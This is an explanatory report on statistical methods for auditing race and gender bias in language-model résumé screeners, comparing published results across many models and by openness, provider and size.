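The difference between the two models' gaps is −0.26 points, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.71 to +0.20. Because the interval includes zero, the data don't show which model has the larger gap.

The difference is clearer between GLM-5.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, whose gaps are −1.60 and −0.16 points. The difference is −1.44 points, with an interval from −1.83 to −1.05, and is more than seven standard errors from zero. GLM-5.1 favoured Black-named applicants more strongly than Llama-3.3-70B in this test.

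These calculations ignore that both models judged the same profiles. Two models' results on the same questions are usually correlated, so comparing them question by question removes some of the noise. Miller calls this a "free" improvement in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparisons in general. For a callback gap, each pair of résumés gets a value of +1 if the model accepts only the one with the White name, −1 if it accepts only the one with the Black name, and 0 otherwise. The auditor subtracts model B's value from model A's for every pair, averages the differences, and resamples by posting to get an interval.

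The improvement may be smaller for callback gaps than for ordinary test scores. Models' test scores rise and fall together mainly because some questions are harder for every model. In a paired-résumé test, comparing two versions of the same résumé already cancels out its strength within each model, so the models' results move together only if the same name changes flip both models' decisions.

The published counts limit how much the paired method could help in comparing GPT-4o-mini, which had 908 discordant pairs, with Claude 3 Haiku, which had 2,282. Overlap would be greatest if Claude 3 Haiku flipped in the same direction as GPT-4o-mini on all 908. Treating pairs as independent, $z$ would then be about −1.7, which would still not be significant.

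An auditor also has to decide whether to test if two models behave differently or if one is fairer. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of +2.12 and Llama-3.1-8B's of −3.01 are 5.13 points apart, but they favour opposite groups, so Llama-3.1-8B is only 0.89 points further from equal treatment. That smaller difference is still significant, at about three standard errors.

One way to check the whole procedure is to run the same model twice and analyse the runs as if they came from two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind. If much more than 5 percent of such tests show a difference, the standard errors are too small.

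### Many models and uncertain rankings

Testing more models makes a false positive more likely. If fourteen models all had a true gap of zero and each test had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 51 percent, assuming independent tests. Comparing every pair of models would take 91 tests.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For the fourteen racial gaps that Gao and colleagues tested, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0036. The gaps for Grok-4.1-fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini-2.5-flash (p = 0.041) are then no longer significant, but the other eight significant gaps remain significant.

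The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, instead of the chance of having any at all. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position $k$, that is no greater than

$$\frac{k}{m}\times 0.05$$

The last-ranked result whose p-value meets its threshold counts as significant, as do all those ranked before it. Grok-4.1-fast ranks ninth of fourteen and meets its threshold of 0.032, but Gemini-2.5-flash ranks tenth and doesn't meet its threshold of 0.036. The conclusion about Grok-4.1-fast depends on which correction is used, which is a reason to choose one before seeing the data.

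*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) compared five pairs of groups in each of 18 models and found that 54 of the 90 hiring differences were significant without correction for multiple comparisons. Chance alone would produce about four or five, so most of the 54 are probably real, but the count doesn't show which are false positives. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* gives more weight to whether models agree in direction than to any single significant result. This is sensible, although models trained on similar data may agree because of that data, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

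Before comparing individual models, an auditor can run one overall test of whether any of them differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an F-test for this purpose. With only two models, the test is equivalent to checking whether the interval for their difference excludes zero.

Ranking models by their estimated gaps can make the results look more certain than they are. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the three estimates closest to zero are −0.14 for GPT-5.4-mini and −0.16 for both Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-oss-120b, but we can't tell from this evidence which of the three is fairest. Each model's interval includes zero and extends well past the other two estimates. If a model had no gap and its estimate were as noisy as GPT-oss-120b's, that estimate would still miss zero by about 0.18 points on average.

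Resampling the job postings can show how uncertain the models' ranking is. The auditor ranks all the models again on each new sample, and should then report the range of places each one occupies, such as first to sixth.

### Pooling results across models

An auditor may want an average gap for a whole group of models, such as all the open-weight ones. The simplest method gives the most weight to the most precise estimates and assumes that every model has the same true gap. Random-effects pooling allows the true gaps to differ. If $\tau$ is the estimated standard deviation of those true gaps, each model gets the weight

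$$w_i=\frac{1}{SE_i^2+\tau^2}$$

For the thirteen models released since 2024 in Gao and colleagues' data, the simple method gives an average of −0.69 points, with an interval from −0.77 to −0.61. Gemma-4-31B, which has the fewest discordant pairs, gets 19 percent of the weight, and Llama-3.1-8B gets 3 percent. With random effects, $\tau$ is about 0.56 points and the weights are nearly equal. The average becomes −0.77, with a much wider interval, from −1.24 to −0.31.

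Even that wider interval describes only the average gap. Another model from the same population could plausibly have a gap anywhere from about −2.1 to +0.5 points, so an employer choosing one model should look at that model's own result. The calculation also treats the thirteen models as a random sample, which they aren't, and much of the spread comes from Llama-3.1-8B alone.

Wang and colleagues pooled their 20 instruction-tuned models in this way, with an adjustment that widens the interval when there are few models. In their main regression, they grouped the data by the 177 occupations because they thought 20 models were too few for reliable standard errors grouped by model. Black candidates had an advantage of 8 percent in the regression and 9 percent in the pooled estimate.

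### Supporting a finding of no bias

A result that isn't significant may mean that the model treats applicants equally or that the test was too small to detect a gap. The auditor can distinguish between the two by calculating the test's detection floor, the smallest gap it could reliably have found. By convention, "reliably" means 80 percent of the time, which requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors. Vohra and Ravikiran's standard error for shortlisting decisions was 0.167 percentage points, so their detection floor was 0.467 points.

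For a yes-or-no test, the floor depends on the number of pairs $n$ and the share of them that are discordant, $D$:

$$\text{floor}\approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{D}{n}}$$

An auditor can estimate $D$ from a small pilot and then work out how many pairs to test. The table uses the discordant shares of two of Gao and colleagues' models:

| Pairs | Floor if 5.8% are discordant | Floor if 15.2% are discordant |
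|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.8 points | 7.7 points |
| 2,000 | 1.5 points | 2.4 points |
| 24,024 | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |

An audit with 200 résumés would therefore usually miss a gap as large as the ones in the field experiments with human employers. Differences between models are even harder to detect. If two models are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the smallest detectable difference between them is about 1.4 times the smallest detectable gap in one model, so the auditor needs twice as many pairs to detect a difference of the same size.

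An auditor can check the floor in practice by adding a disparity of known size to the results and seeing whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their medical triage rankings. Planted disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 came back as 0.48 and 0.19, both clearly different from zero. Those of 0.10 and 0.05 came back as 0.08 and 0.03, with intervals that included zero. The analysis could therefore detect large disparities, but not reliably the small ones in dispute. This check tests only the analysis and could be passed even if the model had failed to recognize the names, so the auditor also needs the recognition check.

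An equivalence test provides the strongest support for a finding of no bias. The auditor first sets a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. At the usual 5 percent threshold, the data rule out a gap beyond the margin in either direction if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin.

Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from the disparities in the earlier charitable-aid benchmark. For hiring rankings, the margin was 0.067 of a rank position. Their first sample could rule out only disparities larger than 0.174, so the test failed. After they added 12,000 places in ranked lists, the bound fell to 0.052 and the test succeeded (p = 0.013). They fixed the margin before collecting the extra data, but they disclosed that they decided to collect that data after seeing the first estimate. In lending and triage, the detection floors for rankings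 were 0.132 and 0.232, so disparities of the published size could still exist there.

Their result for hiring ratings shows that a gap can be distinguishable from zero and still pass an equivalence test. Black names had a 0.047-point advantage, with a 95 percent interval of 0.002 to 0.092, which just excluded zero before correction for multiple tests. But the equivalence test ruled out an advantage as large as the 0.090-point margin (p = 0.029). This supports concluding that any advantage was smaller than the one in the aid benchmark, not that there was none. The bounds may be slightly too tight because they leave out variation between repeated runs.

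Two models with the same gap can differ in how well the data support a finding of no bias. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-oss-120b both have a gap of −0.16 points. With a margin of half a point, Llama-3.3-70B would pass because its 90 percent interval runs from about −0.36 to +0.03. GPT-oss-120b would narrowly fail because its interval runs from about −0.53 to +0.21.

The margin should reflect how selective the employer is. One percentage point is a small difference for a screener that accepts 60 percent of applicants. But if a screener accepts 4 percent of White applicants, a one-point margin would allow it to accept only 3 percent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. For a selective employer, it makes more sense to set the margin as a ratio and convert it to percentage points at the expected acceptance rate.

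## What published comparisons found, model by model

Veldanda and colleagues ran one of the first audits of résumé-screening models in 2023, and later researchers disagree about what it found. Gao and colleagues report that it detected no bias by race or gender. Gaebler and colleagues, who found disparities favouring women and minorities, list it among the studies that found disparities in the opposite direction. The résumés in the audit differed in education, experience and skills, so even a clear gap would have been hard to attribute to race or gender.

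Gaebler and colleagues avoided this problem by making eight versions of each of their 801 teaching applications, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They tested two models from OpenAI, two from Mistral and four from Anthropic. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones, though Mistral's models showed smaller differences. On GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interview transcripts, told the model to follow anti-discrimination rules, or replaced the Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

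Knowledge at Wharton describes a later round of this work with eleven models, in which the differences were in the same direction and often only a few percentage points. *JobFair* (2024) compared male, female and neutral versions of each résumé and found a significant gender gap favouring women in seven of ten models, which it called reverse bias.

### Fourteen models on the same job postings

Gao and colleagues started from 6,007 real US postings for entry-level jobs, which they picked by title words such as "analyst" and "assistant". They matched the mix of employers to the large companies in Kline and colleagues' field experiment. Each request gave the model the employer's name, the job title, the location and the posting date, but no job description. A short profile of the applicant's education and past jobs followed, and the model had to answer yes or no. The gender test used 48,048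 pairs of profiles per model, twice as many as the racial test.

The table gives the callback gaps in percentage points. A positive gap means the model favoured White or male names, and a dagger marks a gap whose 95 percent interval includes zero. The dates come from the paper, except for Claude Haiku 4.5, which is listed under its actual release date.

| Model | Released | White minus Black | Male minus female |
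|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35† | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16† | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | −0.37 | −0.03† |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16† | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
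| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | −0.40 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14† | +0.11† |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model that favoured White names and the only one that clearly favoured men. All thirteen later models have a negative racial estimate, and nine of those gaps are significant before correction for multiple tests. Ten of the twelve later models with gender results significantly favoured women. Because the models judged the same profiles, their agreement is weaker evidence than thirteen separate experiments would be, but it is too consistent to be explained by chance in a few models.

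The results for GPT-oss-120b deserve less trust than the rest. The model accepted 13 percent of applicants in the racial test and 45 percent in the gender test, although both tests used the same prompt and the same kind of profile. No other model's acceptance rate differed by more than nine percentage points between the two tests. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could come from a misprint or a change in how the researchers ran the model.

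Gao and colleagues also report that models favouring Black names tend to favour women as well, and suggest that a single feature of post-training could cause both gaps. But the correlation across the thirteen models with both results is only 0.31, and it falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the later models, an auditor can infer almost nothing about the gender gap from the racial gap. Claude 3 Haiku has the largest gender gap but no clear racial gap, while Llama-3.1-8B has the largest racial gap and a modest gender gap.

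### Did the direction of bias reverse after 2023?

The paper's main claim is that bias reversed between model generations, from favouring White and male names in 2023 to favouring Black and female names afterwards, and has since moved towards neutrality. GPT-3.5-turbo's bias in this test is not due to chance. If its underlying judgments follow a bell curve, a 2.12-point gap at its 91 percent acceptance rate corresponds to a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. The same calculation gives 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B, even though its gap in points is larger.

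But that is only one model, and other audits of models from 2023 found different results. Most of the models Gaebler and colleagues tested date from that year, and they tended to favour women and minorities. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) also tested older models: three sizes of Llama 2, early Mistral and Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Across all of them, a woman was 14 percent more likely to be hired than a man with the same résumé.

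Findings differ between studies even for GPT-3.5. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) had twelve models score how well a résumé matched a job, from 1 to 10. They used 400 real résumé-job pairs, half of them good matches, from 40 occupational groups, and made 80 versions of each pair by changing the name and the college. GPT-3.5-turbo's scores showed no effect of gender, and the only effect of race was a penalty of about 0.01 points for Black names in occupations with many White workers.

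| Audit | What GPT-3.5 had to produce | Direction of its bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no | Favoured White and male names |
| Gaebler and colleagues | A rating from 1 to 5 | Favoured women and minorities |
| Iso and colleagues | A score from 1 to 10 | Almost none |

The results in the first two rows conflict. Gaebler and colleagues' extra tests rule out some explanations, because GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern when it received only a résumé and when it skipped the written summary. But the studies also used different materials. Gaebler and colleagues used full applications for one occupation, teaching, while Gao and colleagues used brief invented profiles for many corporate jobs. The audits may also have tested different versions of GPT-3.5, since OpenAI released several. Until someone runs both designs on the same version, the finding that GPT-3.5-turbo favours White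 names can't be generalised beyond the model and test that produced it.

The oldest models Iso and colleagues tested had stronger biases, but not in a consistent direction. The first Llama model, from early 2023, showed a significant racial bias in about 80 percent of occupations and a gender bias in about 60 percent. In occupations with few White workers, it scored Hispanic names 0.31 points above White names and Asian names 0.24 points below them. It also screened applicants only about as well as chance. Given one suitable and one unsuitable résumé, it would have scored the suitable one higher about half the time, compared with 80 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo and about 90 percent for the best later models. Its biases are therefore a poor guide to how the usable screeners of 2023 behaved.

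In that study, bias by name faded with newer releases of Llama and Yi, an open-weight family from the Chinese company 01.AI, but the third version of Mistral still treated names differently. Bias by type of college rose from 20 percent of occupations for Llama 3 to 40 percent for Llama 3.1.

The second half of the claim, that models have since moved towards neutrality, fits gender better than race. Averaging Gao and colleagues' results by the year of release gives the following:

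| Released | Average racial gap | Average gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −1.0 | −2.3 |
| 2025 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 2026 | −0.9 | −0.3 |

The racial gap shows no steady trend, and the newest model, GLM-5.1, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The advantage for women shrinks each year. Claude 3 Haiku accounts for much of the 2024 average, which is still −1.1 without it. With four or five models a year from different companies, the evidence is suggestive at best.

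### Black men and Black women

A racial gap averaged over men and women can hide opposite gaps within each group. An and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs, with race and gender assigned at random. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, the researchers report that the models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men, even when qualifications were identical.

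This seems to contradict the finding that models from 2024 onwards favour Black names, but both can be true. Suppose a screener accepts Black men 2 points less often than White men, and Black women 3 points more often than White women. With equal numbers of men and women, its racial gap is

$$\frac{(+2)+(-3)}{2}=-0.5$$

An auditor who published only that figure would report a slight advantage for Black applicants, close to GPT-4o-mini's −0.61, even though Black men would still lose interviews because of their names.

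Each of Gao and colleagues' racial pairs compares two men or two women, but their published gaps combine the results for men and women. Their profiles cover all four combinations of race and gender, so the same data could show whether any of the fourteen models penalises Black men. For now, their results can't be used to dismiss An and colleagues' finding. An auditor who tests both race and gender should publish the racial gap separately for men and women, which takes no extra requests to the models.

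### When a man and a woman compete directly

Rozado found the most uniform preference for women. Each of the 22 models made 1,400 choices between two CVs, two for each of ten job descriptions in 70 occupations, with the names swapped the second time. The models picked the woman 56.9 percent of the time, and the preference was significant in all 22. Adding a line stating each candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9 percent. Replacing the names with neutral labels, and balancing which label went to which CV, produced an even split.

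When the same models scored CVs one at a time on a scale of 1 to 10, women's average advantage was only 0.09 standard deviations, and no individual model's difference was significant. So an employer whose software scores applicants separately shouldn't expect anything like a 57–43 split.

*FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B on real résumés from ten fields, using both scores and rankings. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked a man against a woman, the man's average place was 1.11 and the woman's 1.89, so it put the man first 89 percent of the time. This result is very different from Rozado's, where the same model significantly favored women.

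Rozado's result is the more believable of the two. Wen and colleagues built the résumés in each comparison from different originals, so the men's may have been better. They give no margins of error. Their rankings also contain a mistake, because the average ranks of two candidates must add up to 3, and the average ranks GPT-4o gave add up to 2.65.

When Wen and colleagues added signs of race to résumés, Llama 3.3 70B scored them 0.26 to 0.36 points lower, which is why they name it the most biased model. But the White versions also dropped by 0.30, and the Black versions scored only 0.05 points below them. The Black-White difference was even smaller in the other four models. Llama 3.3 70B evidently reacted much more to the editing than to race, which agrees with its near-zero racial gap in Gao and colleagues' audit. The only sizeable difference between groups was in GPT-4o, which scored Asian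 versions 0.24 points above White ones.

### A zero average with opposite gaps by occupation

*Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026, tested six models across 98 US occupations. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the models as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek 3.2 and Mistral Large 3. The researchers had the models write 35,280 résumés, changing the applicant's gender while keeping other conditions the same, and then had models score the résumés and suggest a salary.

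Averaged over all occupations, men and women scored almost the same. But women scored about 2.7 percent lower than men in occupations where they hold fewer than 10 percent of jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80 percent. The small difference in scores had a larger effect in a simulated first round of screening, where women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through. That gap was bigger than any in Gao and colleagues' panel except Claude 3 Haiku's, which favored women.

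The men's and women's résumés differed, so the 4.8 points are not quite a callback gap. The models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties. Even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, a separate program could tell from the wording, 81 percent of the time, whether a résumé was for a man or a woman. The models also scored an identical document differently when only the stated gender changed. An applicant who uses a chatbot to write a résumé could therefore be disadvantaged by both the wording and the scoring, and a paired-résumé test would detect only the bias in scoring.

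Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, commenting in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), thinks the cancelling gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted each other. The mix of jobs can certainly change an audit's result. Take a screener with a gap of +4 points in male-dominated jobs and −4 in female-dominated ones. If 70 percent of the postings in an audit are for male-dominated jobs, the overall gap is

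$$0.7\times 4-0.3\times 4=+1.6$$

Reversing the proportions gives −1.6, so two careful auditors could report opposite biases in the same model. This might explain part of the disagreement over GPT-3.5 and gender, since most teachers are women.

Occupation can't account for all the disagreement between the two studies, because Rozado's models preferred women in all 70 occupations, including the male-dominated ones, though the difference for carpenters wasn't significant. Both studies found that models chose women more often in occupations that employ more women, with a correlation of 0.48 in Rozado's, but they disagree on whether the preference ever reverses to favor men. Rozado tested older models that made direct choices, while the PNAS study used newer ones that scored résumés written by models. Nobody has yet separated the effects of these differences.

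When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the six models also recommended paying women 1.6 percent less on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. When a name signalled gender instead, five of the six still recommended less for women in occupations with a wide pay gap, while GPT 5.4 recommended more. Most of the older models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested were also more likely to recommend hiring women but proposed lower pay for them. A screener that also proposes salaries therefore needs a separate test for pay bias, whatever its callback gap.

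Employers can't count on a prompt instruction to correct this bias. Carrasco Farré reports that asking the models to be neutral hardly changed the scores, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent.

Checking for gaps by occupation takes a large sample. An audit of 24,000 pairs, spread evenly over 98 occupations, has about 245 pairs in each. If 5.8 percent of pairs are discordant, as with GPT-3.5-turbo, the smallest detectable gap in a single occupation is about 4.3 points, barely low enough to find the largest gap in the PNAS study. Grouping the occupations into five bands by their share of women gives 4,800 pairs per band and lowers the smallest detectable gap to about 1 point. An employer who recruits for only a few kinds of job can use the whole sample for those jobs.

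### Which disagreements are real

Most of these audits differ in several respects at once, as the table shows.

| Audit | Sign of the group | Task | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Names and pronouns | Rating | Favoured women | Generally favoured minorities |
| Gao and colleagues, models since 2024 | Names | Yes or no | Mostly favoured women | No gap, or favoured Black names |
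| An and colleagues | Randomly assigned identities | Score | Favoured women | Penalised Black men |
| Iso and colleagues, newest GPT and Llama models | Names | Score | No effect | No effect |
| Rozado | Names | Choice of two | Favoured women | Not tested |
| Wen and colleagues | Names and activities | Score and ranking | Varied by model | Small Black–White differences in scores |
| *Automating inequality?* | Stated gender or names | Score and salary | Depended on the occupation | Not tested |

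The fourth row seems to contradict the second, probably because the methods differ. Iso and colleagues used a type of regression that sets weak effects to exactly zero, so their zeros mean that no effect was strong enough to keep. A model with a gap of half a point in its yes-or-no decisions could easily get a zero. The names also differ. Iso and colleagues generated names for several countries and languages, including Zulu and Twi, which is spoken in Ghana. A model might treat such names as foreign, whereas Lakisha and Jamal are distinctively African American.

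Studies disagree about GPT-3.5's preferences by race and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's preferences by gender even though the tasks, groups and models are similar, which makes these disagreements harder to explain. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it is easy to tell which study is weaker. For the other disagreements, an auditor who wants to know which result applies to a particular screener should start with the study whose task and type of job are closest to the employer's.

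### What this supports about current models

Recent models have not shown the average preference for White names that human employers showed in the field experiments. The four models from 2026 in Gao and colleagues' panel have racial gaps between −0.14 and −1.60 points, and none of their intervals extends beyond +0.21 in favour of White names. The null results from Vohra and Ravikiran and from Chen and Xiao are consistent with this, since a model like GPT-5.4-mini would show no clear gap in most tests. A model like GLM-5.1 might well show one, so the null results don't mean that every recent model treats names equally. They also don't cover prompts with a company description, which produced much larger gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiment.

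The evidence on gender is now mixed. Tests of models up to 2025 usually found that they favoured women, as did the recent Japanese test of five models. But the PNAS study, which used several of the strongest models of early 2026, found that women were disadvantaged in the jobs where they are scarcest. That study covered only English and the US labour market, and as Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out, the pattern varied by model and by how the prompt conveyed gender.

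There is much less evidence on racial bias for the most capable proprietary models than for their cheaper versions. The recent proprietary models that Gao and colleagues tested are all small or fast variants, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the PNAS study, which included GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, varied only gender. An employer who screens thousands of résumés may well choose a cheaper version to save money, in which case the published racial gaps are relevant.

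## Whether openness, provider or size predicts the gap

The published comparisons don't support predicting a model's demographic gap from whether it is open-weight or proprietary, which company made it, or how large it is. Each of these seems to predict the gap in some tests, but in others the pattern disappears or reverses.

### Openness

The table regroups Gao and colleagues' results to compare open-weight with proprietary models, which their study didn't do. It leaves out GPT-3.5-turbo, their only model from 2023, because including it would mix the effect of openness with that of model age. Gaps are in percentage points, and a negative gap favours Black or female names.

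| | Proprietary | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested on race | 6 | 7 |
| Range of racial gaps | −0.14 to −0.70 | −0.16 to −3.01 |
| Average racial gap | −0.43 | −1.10 |
| Models tested on gender | 5 | 7 |
| Range of gender gaps | +0.11 to −5.80 | −0.18 to −2.12 |
| Average gender gap | −1.60 | −0.81 |

Four of the seven open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B) have larger racial gaps than any proprietary model. The other three fall within the proprietary range, and two of them are closer to zero than five of the six proprietary models.

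The open-weight models have the larger average gap on race, but on gender the proprietary models do. The gender result depends on Claude 3 Haiku, a proprietary model with the largest gender gap of all. Without it, the proprietary average shrinks to −0.55, and the open-weight models have the larger average gap on gender too. The largest racial gap belongs to Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model.

The open-weight model has the larger racial gap in 31 of the 42 possible pairings of an open-weight model with a proprietary one. If the labels were assigned at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18 percent of the time, so openness may make no difference. It could also make a substantial difference, since the open-weight models vary so much that a sample of this size can reliably detect only an average difference of at least about 1.1 points. Eleven of the thirteen racial gaps are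 smaller than that. Openness alone doesn't determine a model's gap, because the gaps of the two groups overlap.

Openness is confounded here with company, as well as with size and release date. Three of the four open-weight models with the largest racial gaps come from Chinese companies, and the panel has no proprietary Chinese model for comparison.

Comparing models from the same company removes part of this problem. OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.4-mini and open-weight GPT-oss-120b have almost identical racial gaps, −0.14 and −0.16. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash and Gemma-4-31B have gaps of −0.37 and −0.67, a difference that chance could easily produce, and they don't clearly differ on gender either. The OpenAI models do clearly differ on gender, with gaps of +0.11 for GPT-5.4-mini and −0.68 for GPT-oss-120b, but GPT-oss-120b's acceptance rate changed without explanation between the two tests.

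### A second panel points the other way

Tan and colleagues tested ten proprietary and eight open-weight models on their Singapore résumés. In one format, a model compared a résumé containing ethnic and gender markers with a neutral version and could declare a tie. In the other, it scored all 41 résumés for a job from 1 to 100, and the researchers recorded how often each group received the top score.

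They summarised each model with two measures. The spread is the best-treated group's rate minus the worst-treated group's. The distance from equal treatment is how far the average across groups lies from the ideal, which is a 50 percent win rate in comparisons and a 100 percent top-score rate in scoring. Suppose the best-treated group beats the neutral résumé 66 percent of the time, the worst-treated group 58 percent, and the average group 62 percent. Then

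$$\text{spread}=0.66-0.58=0.08,\qquad \text{distance}=\frac{|0.62-0.50|}{0.50}=0.24$$

Averaged over both formats, the spread is 0.054 for the open-weight models and 0.079 for the proprietary ones. Six of the seven smallest spreads belong to open-weight models, but so does the largest, Gemma 3 12B's 0.120. Randomly assigned labels would separate the two groups at least this well about 8 percent of the time. This evidence favours open-weight models and is slightly stronger than that from Gao and colleagues' racial results, which favour proprietary ones.

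The spread in top-score rates depends on how often a model awards the top score as well as on demographic bias, and the callback gap likewise depends on the acceptance rate. With the original scoring prompt, Mistral Small gave the average group the top score for 67.2 percent of jobs, with a spread of 8.5 points. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 11.1 percent and 3.6 points. Qwen's spread was less than half of Mistral's but much larger relative to its average rate.

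The distance has a more basic weakness because the neutral résumés lacked the section that contained the markers, and Chen and Xiao found that models favour résumés with an extra section, whatever it signals. In the scoring format, a model that makes fine distinctions will rarely give 41 résumés the same score. The spread is therefore the better guide to how models treat different groups.

### Claims that open models are less fair

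In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) report an advantage for proprietary models. They tested four proprietary and four open-weight models on twelve datasets in fields from medicine to translation. For hiring, they matched anonymised résumés with jobs and changed only the applicants' identity details. They then converted the differences in acceptance rates into a score from 0 to 1, where higher is fairer.

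| Model | Type | Fairness score in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Proprietary | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | Proprietary | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | Proprietary | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Proprietary | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open-weight | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Open-weight | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Open-weight | 0.13 |

Three of the four open-weight models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and few employers would choose a 1-billion-parameter model to screen résumés. DeepSeek V3 is the only large open-weight model in the test. It scores below all four proprietary models, but one model is not enough to generalize about large open-weight models.

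Mekky and colleagues also found that open-weight models were less consistent across tasks. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.87 in education and 0.16 in film recommendation. On average, an open-weight model's best and worst scores were 0.66 apart, compared with 0.53 for a proprietary model. The difference is modest, and GPT-4.1 was as uneven as most of the open-weight models, with scores from 0.10 to 0.77. Refusals account for some of the low scores. Llama 3.2 3B refused more than 6,200 prompts in one mental-health test, and its empty answers were scored as unfair.

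In the study, proprietary models lead open-weight models by 10.8 points out of 100 when the most harmful applications count for more, and by about 9.5 points when all twelve datasets count equally. The study gives the second figure as 22.8, which needs correcting because the published "unweighted" scores match the results of a single chatbot benchmark.

Some claims about openness come from studies that never tested a proprietary model. *Open source AI hiring bots favor men, leave women hanging* (Claburn, 2025) reports on an audit of six open-weight models. That audit, *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025), used 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal. It gave each model an advertisement, but no résumés, and asked whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", who were equally qualified.

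The researchers then swapped the order of "Mr." and "Ms." in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the woman.

| Model | Original order | Order swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 87.3 | 99.2 | 93.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.2 | 99.5 | 86.4 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 61.3 | 79.6 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 1.4 | 99.9 | 50.6 |

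Ministral chose almost entirely by the order of the options, so it looks like the model most biased against women in one order and most biased in their favour in the other. Averaged over the two orders, three models favour women, two favour men and one is close to even. According to the study's abstract, most of the models tend to favour men, but these averages don't support that claim for the six models, let alone for open-weight models in general.

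Ul Haq and colleagues compared the proprietary JEV with Laya, an open model that also returns probabilities instead of text. Stating that an applicant was Black instead of White improved their rank by 1.8 places with Laya and by 0.2 with JEV, in lists of 41 to 65 applicants. When names indicated race instead, Laya ranked Black applicants about half a place lower than White applicants. Laya was therefore more sensitive to race in this test, but openness may not be the reason, because the two models also come from different companies and differ in other ways.

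### Provider

Models from one company can differ more than models from different companies. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Claude 3 Haiku has a gender gap of −5.80 points, and its successor, Claude Haiku 4.5, has one of −0.41. Meta made both the model with the largest racial gap and one of the models with a racial gap closest to zero. In Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's results, two Meta models of the same size, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, favoured opposite genders.

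Tan and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's family and its bias. Google's five models have spreads from 0.037 to 0.120, almost the full range of the panel. OpenAI's three are closer together, between 0.063 and 0.072, as are Anthropic's two, at 0.091 and 0.109. With two or three models per company, this clustering could be chance, but the panel is too small to rule out a weak provider effect.

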